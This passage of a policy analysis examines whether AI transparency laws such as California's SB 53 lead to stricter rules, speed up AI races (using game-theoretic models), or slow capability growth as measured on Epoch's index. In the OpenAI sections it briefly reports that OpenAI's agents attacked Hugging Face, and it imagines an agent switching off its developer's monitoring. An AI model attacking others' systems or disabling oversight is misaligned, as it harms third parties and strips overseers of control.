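The remaining proposals mostly concern information. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days and disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, which would fill part of the gap that Sarma and colleagues found. According to Jefferson Public Radio, the state would also license auditors and might assign them to developers itself. Rif Saurous of METR had told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on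 good terms with developers.

None of this is law. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January. A bill passed in the ordinary 2027 session would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house voted for it to take effect immediately. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on frontier AI auditing, has asked Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers.

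### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI opposed SB 53 in 2025, but by June 2026 it was proposing a federal law. According to commentators' summaries quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the plan would require the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate the most capable models. The center would recommend safeguards but not "approve or block deployments". OpenAI wanted the federal framework to resemble Illinois's SB 315 and to replace state laws on the same risks.

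OpenAI went further after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that on 21 August the company asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. The change would require developers to monitor these models for serious incidents and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI was the first major laboratory to ask for changes to the law.

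OpenAI's definition of a serious incident was narrow. It covered conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face attack would fit, but an agent that switched off OpenAI's own monitoring without harming anyone else apparently would not, even though it might be an early sign of the same problem.

In September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, and for clear criteria for slowing or stopping the development of new models, according to Arab48's *أوبن إيه آي" تحذر من مخاطر التطوير الذاتي للذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). This was very different from its position in June. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recommended agreeing on safeguards now, "learning from experience", and strengthening the rules as capabilities grow. This approach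 resembles the argument for treating disclosure as groundwork for stricter rules.

OpenAI cites its investigations of the Hugging Face attack and other misbehaviour by its models as reasons for stronger standards. It also had more self-interested reasons to change its mind. Stricter rules seemed likely after the attack, and a company that proposes amendments can influence their wording. OpenAI would also benefit if its rivals had to pay for safeguards that it was already adding. Whatever the company's motives, the attack seems to have changed its position, and SB 53 had not required it to disclose the attack.

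### How a mild law could replace a stricter one

Legislators have limited time, and a governor who has signed an AI safety law can say that the state has dealt with the problem. Companies that have adapted to the law have a reason to defend it, because they know it will not stop them from releasing a model. Anyone who proposes a stricter rule must explain why the existing law isn't enough, which is difficult before the law has produced results.

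New York is the best example of a transparency law taking the place of stricter rules. After Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in California, New York replaced its bill to ban the release of unreasonably dangerous models with a text that copies most of SB 53. Governor Hochul might have weakened the bill anyway, but SB 53 gave her a milder law that a large state had already adopted. Without it, she would have had to negotiate a milder version herself or choose between signing and vetoing the original.

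California's history is harder to interpret. According to the California Legislature's summary, SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, or from using it for anything other than training and evaluation. Newsom vetoed that bill before SB 53 existed, so SB 53 didn't displace it. In 2025, the realistic alternative to SB 53 may have been no law.

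California's later actions make the case for groundwork look stronger. Newsom seems to have remained willing to regulate after signing SB 53, since he endorsed a shutdown power within fourteen months. In his September order, he cited the law as proof that safety rules are compatible with economic growth. But he might have endorsed the same power without SB 53, because the summer's attacks would have alarmed the public either way. If there had been fewer incidents that year, there might have been no proposal to go beyond disclosure.

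### Federal preemption

Transparency rules would be the most lasting substitute for stricter ones if a federal law preempted, or overrode, state laws. A federal standard can be a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which stops them. If Congress adopted the duties in SB 53, California's disclosure law, nationwide and barred states from regulating the same risks, developers would do little more than they already do. California could no longer slow development by introducing shutdown orders or limits on automated research.

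In 2025, Congress considered a spending package that included a moratorium on state AI laws but offered no such standard. The working group published its report during this debate, Government Technology noted. The group argued that good state policies could protect consumers while keeping open "critical pathways for federal action" with comparable protection. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the moratorium. In December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute.

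Newsom has also left room for a federal standard. In his *SB 53 Signing Message*, he wrote that California would need to align its rules with any national standards that maintained or exceeded SB 53's protections. He took a firmer position in November, when he asked Congress and Trump to adopt the state's new framework or use it as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

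As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have preempted state AI laws. *United States*, a late-November overview by Tam, a lawyer, describes bipartisan proposals for audits, incident reports, evaluations before release and ways to shut down dangerous systems, none of which had become law. Several federal drafts would override state rules, including the Senate draft that would let the government block unsafe models. A law like that would remove California's powers but could still slow development, because the federal government could block models itself.

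After the November elections, Congress is less likely to pass a weak federal law that blocks stricter state rules. Democrats will have at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a preemption bill backed by every Republican would still need 16 more votes. A strict safety law would need four Republican senators to reach a vote. Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and 40 House Republicans. Wiblin thinks narrower measures, such as incident reporting to Congress and perhaps kill switches, could attract enough support. Congress could also attach AI provisions to a bill it has to pass, such as a budget, though supporters of preemption could do the same, as they tried to in 2025.

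### Evidence that would separate the two accounts

Both accounts predict that legislators will propose stricter rules after a frightening incident, so the proposals of late 2026 are weak evidence for one over the other. The sources that legislators use in 2027 will be better evidence. If they cite patterns in California's first incident summary, or rewrite a definition because the Department of Technology found that it missed important companies, SB 53 will have worked as its supporters hoped. If their analyses mention only news reports and documents that companies volunteered, the law will have contributed little evidence, though its definitions and offices might still be useful.

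The arguments against stricter bills will also help show whether transparency laws are replacing stricter rules. Opponents who call a shutdown power unworkable would oppose it with or without SB 53. Those who say California should give SB 53 more time are using disclosure as a substitute, particularly if they want a federal law that imposes the same duties and overrides state laws.

A year without a major incident would best test whether transparency laws lead to stricter rules or replace them. If 2027 passed without another attack like the one on Hugging Face and California still used its reports to tighten the law, the evidence in them would be driving the push for stricter rules, as the incidents did in 2026. If the November proposals failed with little notice while companies kept publishing their frameworks, legislators would appear to have accepted disclosure instead of stricter rules.

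## Whether transparency laws could speed up the race

A transparency law would speed up frontier development if it made companies race harder after reading about their rivals, or if it made customers and investors more willing to pay for the next model. There is no good evidence so far that any of these laws has done either. In researchers' models of how companies react to information about rivals, that information can ease competition as well as intensify it.

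### Racing against a visible rival

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a weaker team can catch up by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams and ranges from 0 to 1, at which point a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

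Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. In the model, the leader's safety level is the gap between the teams' capabilities divided by the enmity, or 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

If the leader chose a safety level above 0.4, the weaker team would overtake it. For example, at a safety level of 0.5 the leader would score 0.3, and the weaker team could win by choosing a level just under 0.3. Winning would be worth almost 0.3 to the weaker team, while letting the leader win would be worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. When the leader's safety level is 0.4, both choices are worth 0.2, so the weaker team gains nothing by overtaking. If the weaker team's capability were only 0.3, the leader could be completely safe.

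The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams and gives the average chance of disaster over all the capabilities they might have.

| What each team knows | Enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | Enmity 0.5, maximum capability 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 42% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so the winner is dangerous only when both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races, however strong the teams are. Publishing capabilities therefore raises the risk in the middle column and lowers it in the last one. Armstrong and colleagues say simply in their abstract that information increases the danger, but they acknowledge the exception in their analysis.

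The model does not include time, so it measures how dangerous a race is but does not directly measure its pace. In these cases, however, the more capable team always wins, and it can raise its score only by giving up safety. If a higher score means finishing sooner, a more dangerous race also ends sooner.

### Luck, close races and Sputnik

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extended this model to include races between states and the role of luck. They call how much a small lead raises the chance of winning the "decisiveness" of the race. At a decisiveness of 2, a lead of 0.1 in score gives a team a 55% chance of winning. At 6 the chance is 65%, and at 50 it is 99%.

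In the main simulation, public information is safer than private information when decisiveness is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. When decisiveness is low, luck matters a lot, so cutting precautions gains a team little, and a team that sees it is far behind has even less reason to cut them. In a very decisive race, two teams that discover they are level will each give up a lot of safety for a small lead.

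The space race is an example of a country speeding up after its rival revealed a lead. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. He then made it a priority again, and the United States launched its first satellite within four months. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret by 1990 without prompting its rivals to race. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, and both involve governments, so they are weak evidence about how AI companies behave.

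Frontier AI does not clearly fit one version of the model. Developers can predict fairly well that more computing power will improve their AI systems, which makes the race more decisive. But OpenAI and Anthropic both earn tens of billions of dollars a year, so a company can do well without finishing first. That should reduce enmity, in the model's sense, and make public information less dangerous.

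### What rivals learn from the required documents

These models matter for transparency laws only if rivals learn something new from the required disclosures. SB 53's transparency report is due by the day of release, when competitors can start testing the model themselves. The risk summaries may still contain results that outsiders would find hard to reproduce, such as how well the model hacks with its safeguards switched off. A competitor could use those results to judge how capable the underlying model is.

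The summaries don't have to explain how the developer trained the model, and the developer can redact trade secrets. A competitor might learn that a certain ability is possible but not how to achieve it. That could still help the competitor decide which research to fund. But the leading companies published system cards before SB 53, so the law gives competitors only the information those companies would otherwise have left out.

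News of a powerful unreleased model would probably alarm rivals. But competitors shouldn't see the summaries of risk from internal use that California receives confidentially, or the six-month development plans that signatories of the EU code send to the AI Office.

Safety frameworks give companies another way to react to each other. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets it relax its own rules if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections. Mandatory reports could make it easier for OpenAI to show that this had happened and then relax its rules, much as the teams in the theoretical model do. If the reports showed that the rival had kept its protections, OpenAI would lose that justification for relaxing its own.

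Learning about a rival doesn't always make a company race harder. OpenAI's voluntary announcement about the Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to check its own tests and then pause some of its training.

### Legitimacy and legal certainty

Any legitimacy that a transparency law gives AI companies would speed up development only if some customers or investors are holding back because they distrust those companies. The law would also have to reassure them, and the companies would have to spend the extra money on larger models.

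A small increase in revenue would be enough to cover the cost of compliance. A company earning $70 billion a year could cover even a $200 million compliance bill with 0.3% more revenue. Suppose the company also had a $20 billion computing budget that it planned to triple every year. If its revenue rose by 1% and it added that $700 million to the budget, it would get about 11 days ahead of its plan. The real gain would be smaller, because serving more customers also costs money.

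There is little evidence that transparency laws have sped up the race. Anthropic's revenue grew very quickly in 2026, but its models also improved, and nobody has separated the effect of SB 53 from the effect of better products. System cards can help a developer win federal contracts, but because of federal purchasing rules, not the state laws.

The argument about legal certainty is even weaker. SB 53 leaves claims under other laws in place, so a developer that fully complies still can't be sure what it would owe if one of its models caused harm. A federal standard that overrode state laws would do more to settle that question, particularly if it also limited liability.

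### Protection for established companies

Rules with fixed costs can protect large, established companies, which can spread those costs over more revenue. Darren Kimura of AI Squared made this argument about OpenAI's August 2026 proposal to extend SB 53 to models still in training. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs would fall on "smaller upstarts", while OpenAI might already have the systems and resources to absorb them. AI Squared specialises in AI control systems and might gain customers from stricter rules. Kimura also thought the safeguards might be necessary even if they protected OpenAI from competition.

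OpenAI had made a similar argument in 2025, when it wrote to Newsom to ask for fewer state requirements: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

Neither argument describes the current state laws well, because those laws place most duties on large developers. They would protect established companies much more if legislators lowered the revenue threshold or added expensive duties such as constant monitoring during training.

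Even if the rules kept competitors out, development might slow down. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities. When the same total resources are split among more companies, the industry spends more of them on speed, so fewer companies would mean a slower and safer race. Under the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*, fewer competitors also make disaster less likely when capabilities are public. With enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, the risk rises from 42% with two teams to 67% with five.

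But the total might grow if investors saw that the leading companies had less competition and gave them more money than the whole industry would otherwise have received. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources per company always bring AGI sooner. The effect on pace therefore depends on whether protection from competition attracts new money or only moves existing money around. These results come from theoretical models, and no company is publicly known to have abandoned a frontier model because of a transparency law.

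### Openness as a calming influence

Secrecy can speed up a race when it makes a rival seem stronger than it is. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that accurate information might have prevented this race.

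Accurate information about Soviet missile numbers might have prevented the early rush to build missiles, but the United States kept building after it learned the truth and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. Correcting a mistaken fear may do little once a programme has funding and political support. The Manhattan Project similarly continued after Germany was clearly losing the war, although Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

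SB 53 might discourage companies from bluffing about dangerous capabilities. A company that falsely claimed to have a secret model capable of devastating cyberattacks could violate the law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Exaggerating a model's skill at mathematics probably wouldn't violate that ban.

Openness could also help companies slow down together. Each may be willing to hold back if its rivals do the same, but it needs a way to check that they are. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can each develop at any speed up to a maximum. Safety research advances at a fixed rate below that maximum. Whenever the more capable company gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. They can avoid that risk if both keep pace with safety research. But if each sees the other's progress only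 when the other deploys a model, one can race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds.

A numerical example shows how much the delay matters. Suppose a year at full speed raises a company's profits by about 65% and cuts its rival's by a third. Safety research can keep up with half that speed, and the companies discount future profits at 15% a year. The risk of disaster is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety. The paper's formulas then give these results:

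| Yearly rate of disaster | When both companies can keep to the slower pace |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Never, however open they are |
| 6% | If each sees the other's progress within about 6 months |
| 10% | If each sees it within about 2 years and 4 months |
| 25% or more | Always, however long the delay |

Openness makes a difference only between the two extremes. Even there, both companies might still race, because each expects the other to.

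SB 53 does little to shorten the delay, since its public report is due when the model comes out. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company and track its unreleased models. The pacing agreement that the state legislators proposed in September would probably need something similar, because a company could publish every document SB 53 requires and still race in private.

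Faster detection doesn't always help, though. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can't start again once they stop, and neither is sure that its rival will ever stop. If the companies are very slow to detect a stop, both may race forever. If they detect it somewhat faster, each may prefer to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops early. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only when detection is faster still. A modest improvement in transparency could therefore make an early stop less likely.

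Companies might also trade information for a rival's restraint. *The IAEA Solution*, a 2022 paper by Stafford and Trager, models a pact in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the company or country that is behind agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. Transparency laws don't create a bargain like this, because developers have to publish whether or not their rivals hold back.

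California is considering whether to place independent verifiers inside developers' laboratories. If the verifiers reported only to the state, officials would know more about unreleased models, but developers would still have to guess whether their rivals were holding back. If developers saw the findings too, they could check each other's restraint, but they might also discover that the race was closer than they had thought and speed up.

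## Release dates and capability growth before and after the laws

The best AI models improved at least as fast in the eight months after SB 53 took effect as in the year before. That makes a very large slowdown unlikely, but the available measures couldn't detect a delay of a few weeks. Too much else changed in the same months to attribute any difference to the law.

### One score from many tests

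A single test soon stops being useful because models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, therefore combines many tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses 41 tests, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

The method comes from education, where examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C. Each test has a difficulty D and a slope α, which measures how sharply the test separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model's expected score on a test is

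1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of the ARC-AGI puzzles, which have a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. A model with an index score of 140 should solve 25% of them, and a model with a score of 150 should solve 72%. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only the test results.

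Epoch's index uses an arbitrary scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that a model completes half the time.

Existing scores change whenever Epoch AI adds new results. Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 in the table from the summer of 2026, behind GPT-5.5 Pro, but held the record with 162.5 in the 1 September edition.

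### The record before and after

In Epoch AI's September edition, seven models set new records in 2025 and four between January and June 2026. GPT-6 Astra came out two days after that edition, and its Epoch page lists a score of 167. Each rate in the table is the gain between two records divided by the time between them.

| Period | First record | Last record | Gain | Days | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
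| Before SB 53 | o1, 17 December 2024 (142.7) | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 (155.1) | 12.4 | 359 | 12.6 |
| After SB 53 | GPT-5.2 Pro (155.1) | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 (167) | 11.9 | 266 | 16.4 |
| Before the EU duties | o1 (142.7) | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 (150.0) | 7.3 | 233 | 11.5 |
| After the EU duties | GPT-5 (150.0) | GPT-6 Astra (167) | 17.0 | 392 | 15.8 |

Progress seems to have sped up after both dates, but much of the difference comes from starting the count at o1. That model was about 1.6 points above Epoch's trend line when it came out, which makes growth over the following year look slow. If the count starts three months earlier with o1-mini, which scored 136.6, the frontier rose by 14.8 points per year in both the period before SB 53 and the period before the EU duties.

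The end point is also uncertain, because Astra's score comes from a later edition than the others. Fable 5's score changed by 1.5 points between two editions. If Astra's score were 1.5 points too high, the rate after SB 53 would be 14.3 points a year instead of 16.4.

Epoch's own estimates use all the records and are steadier. The September edition gives 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends*, last updated three weeks before SB 53 took effect, gives an earlier estimate of 15.5 points a year since the start of 2024, with a 90% interval of 13 to 18. The periods overlap and the older interval includes both estimates, so these two figures don't show that the law slowed development, nor does the table alone show that the law sped it up.

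A better check is to compare the later records with the trend from before the law. A line through the nine earlier records, from o1-mini to GPT-5.2 Pro, rises by 13.1 points a year. GPT-5.3 Codex, the first record of 2026, was almost exactly on that line. The next three were 1 to 3 points above it, and Astra was 3 points above.

The clearest acceleration on the index came long before any of these laws took effect. Epoch AI found that the pace nearly doubled in April 2024, from about 8 to about 15 points a year. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) links the faster pace to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Three of the paper's four measures accelerated, and the exception was a set of programming tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

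One stretch of 2026 does look slow. No model in Epoch's data beat Fable 5 between 9 June and 1 September, a gap of 12 weeks. Since February 2024, a model had typically led for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face attack fell within this gap, but the gap had begun six weeks earlier. Astra then more than made up for the slowdown.

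Both leading companies have since released new models. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026), and OpenAI followed later that month with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI claims in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* a gain of 5.2 points over GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. That gain is on a single test, so it can't be used to extend the index. Epoch's trend line stood at 168 in mid-November.

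### Gaps between releases

Companies release many small or cheap models that have little to do with the frontier. The next table therefore includes only the days on which a company beat its previous best score in Epoch's September edition, which covers releases up to 13 August 2026. Each gap between those days is counted in the year it ended.

| Developer | Own records, 2025 | Average gap | Own records, 2026 to 13 August | Average gap |
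|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5 | 72 days | 3 | 44 days |
| Anthropic | 5 | 80 days | 4 | 49 days |
| Google | 4 | 86 days | 2 | 134 days |
| Meta | 1 | 257 days | 3 | 162 days |
| xAI | 3 | 70 days | 3 | 133 days |

The average gap between releases shrank at three companies and grew at two. The burden view predicts that it would grow at all five, because paperwork would delay every covered model. But a few long gaps affect these averages heavily. Meta's average for 2026 includes a full year between Llama 4 and Muse Spark, and xAI's includes more than seven months after Grok 4, most of which passed before SB 53 took effect.

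The August cut-off makes OpenAI's average gap between records in 2026 look shorter, because it excludes Astra, which came 133 days after the company's previous record. Including Astra raises the average to 67 days, close to the figure for 2025. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models. That was 84 days after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 followed 69 days later.

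Competition can affect a launch date more visibly than these laws have. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. Storyboard18's *OpenAI fast-tracks GPT-5.2 launch after internal ‘code red’* attributes the timing to competition from Google, which had released Gemini 3 in November. Sam Altman paused other projects so that staff could respond. The launch came three weeks before SB 53 took effect, which might otherwise look like an attempt to beat the deadline.

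### From training to release

If the laws delay launches, the time between finishing a model and releasing it should now be longer. Developers rarely publish when they finished training or testing a model, so there is little evidence on this.

The time between a model's knowledge cutoff and its release gives a rough idea of how long the developer took to finish training and testing it. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's cutoff as April 2026, and the model came out a little over four months after the end of that month. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives a May cutoff for Claude Opus 5, which was released on 24 July, less than two months after the end of May. OpenAI had held back some work on Astra over security in August, which may explain part of the difference.

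Long waits between announcement and release are not new either. Epoch's summer table dates the announcement of OpenAI's o3 to 20 December 2024 and its release to 16 April 2025, 117 days later. None of the transparency laws applied to o3 during that time.

### Why the comparison cannot isolate the laws

A proper test would compare developers that the laws cover with similar ones that they don't, but SB 53 probably covers every leading American developer. Chinese companies come closest to being a comparison group outside the laws. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained its V4-Pro model with just under a tenth of the computing power at which the state laws would apply.

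On 1 January 2026, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 8.6 points. By mid-August the lead had shrunk to about 5 points, as people who consider the laws a burden would expect. Astra then widened it to almost 10, assuming no Chinese company had released a better model in the meantime. The lead had also fluctuated before the law, falling from 9.6 points to 3 in January 2025 when DeepSeek released its R1 model. Chinese developers face different limits on chips and money. Epoch AI also sees some evidence that developers who release their weights, as many Chinese companies do, tune their models more aggressively to benchmarks.

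The date SB 53 took effect, 1 January 2026, also doesn't cleanly separate the periods before and after the law. Companies knew the bill's outline from July 2025, so those that prepared early would have done some of the compliance work in the "before" period. Those that already published frameworks and system cards also had less to change in January than a comparison of the two periods assumes.

AI was also doing more of the research. Anthropic says Claude helps write more than 90% of the code changes the company adopts (Moise, *Anthropic lansează Claude Fable 5.2*, 2026). OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for its ability to speed up AI development, the first of its public models to get that rating (InfoCity, *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol*, 2026). If AI assistance raised the pace of development by 25% and the laws cut it by 20%, the two effects would cancel out,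 since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1.

The assistance could be much larger than that. METR estimated, with many uncertainties, that internal models roughly double Anthropic's rate of progress, according to Denar's *Anthropic шокираше*. If the same were true of every leading company and nothing else had changed, the index should be rising by about 28 points a year, much faster than it is. Perhaps the estimate is too high, the speed-up is too recent to show, or further gains have become harder to find. The laws could also have slowed progress enough to produce this gap, but nothing in the index favors that explanation over the others.

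A slowdown would have been just as hard to interpret. In early 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic said they could keep increasing the computing power used for reinforcement learning at the same rate for at most another year or two, and Epoch AI warned that progress might soon slow as a result. A slowdown in 2026 could therefore have come from a shortage of chips rather than the laws.

Other government actions also affect the release record. Louie reports in *Claude Fable 5 Arrived, Then the US Government Took It Offline* that the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after its release, and that Anthropic switched the model off for everyone. Anthropic later restored access. Epoch's data still count the record from 9 June, so a chart of the index doesn't show that the order kept customers from using the best model.

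The index also covers few unreleased models. Partners were already using Claude Mythos Preview to find software flaws before its public release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A law that delayed only releases would therefore look like slower progress in the index, and slower research might not show up there if companies released finished models sooner.

Critics also question whether the index measures capability at all. The essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ and argues that modelling assumptions determine the size of each step, so 10 points at one level may not equal 10 at another. Epoch considers the scale linear in theory. If the critics are right, even the finding that the pace held steady depends partly on how Epoch built the scale.

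### How large a slowdown would show

Epoch publishes a range that should contain the next record nine times out of ten. For 12 November 2026, the trend is 168.0 and the bottom of the range is 164.5. To stand out, a record would therefore have to fall about 3.5 points below the trend, which is three months of progress at 14 points a year.

The three-day delay estimated earlier for a $200 million compliance bill would lower the index score by about 0.1 points, even if it affected every leading company. OpenAI's two general pauses in training lasted 25 days. If the whole frontier had stopped for that long, the score would have fallen by about 1 point, which is less than Epoch's revision to Fable 5's score.

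Several low records in a row would be stronger evidence of a delay than one. If a law delayed every record by the same amount, five records might be enough to reveal a delay of roughly two months. A delay at a single company would be harder to see, because a rival could set the record instead.

A lasting slowdown would become easier to detect over time. The frontier would have fallen out of the band by mid-November 2026 only if its growth had been almost 30% slower from the start of the year, at 10 points a year instead of 14. If the band keeps widening at about its recent rate, a slowdown of roughly a sixth would be visible by the end of 2027.
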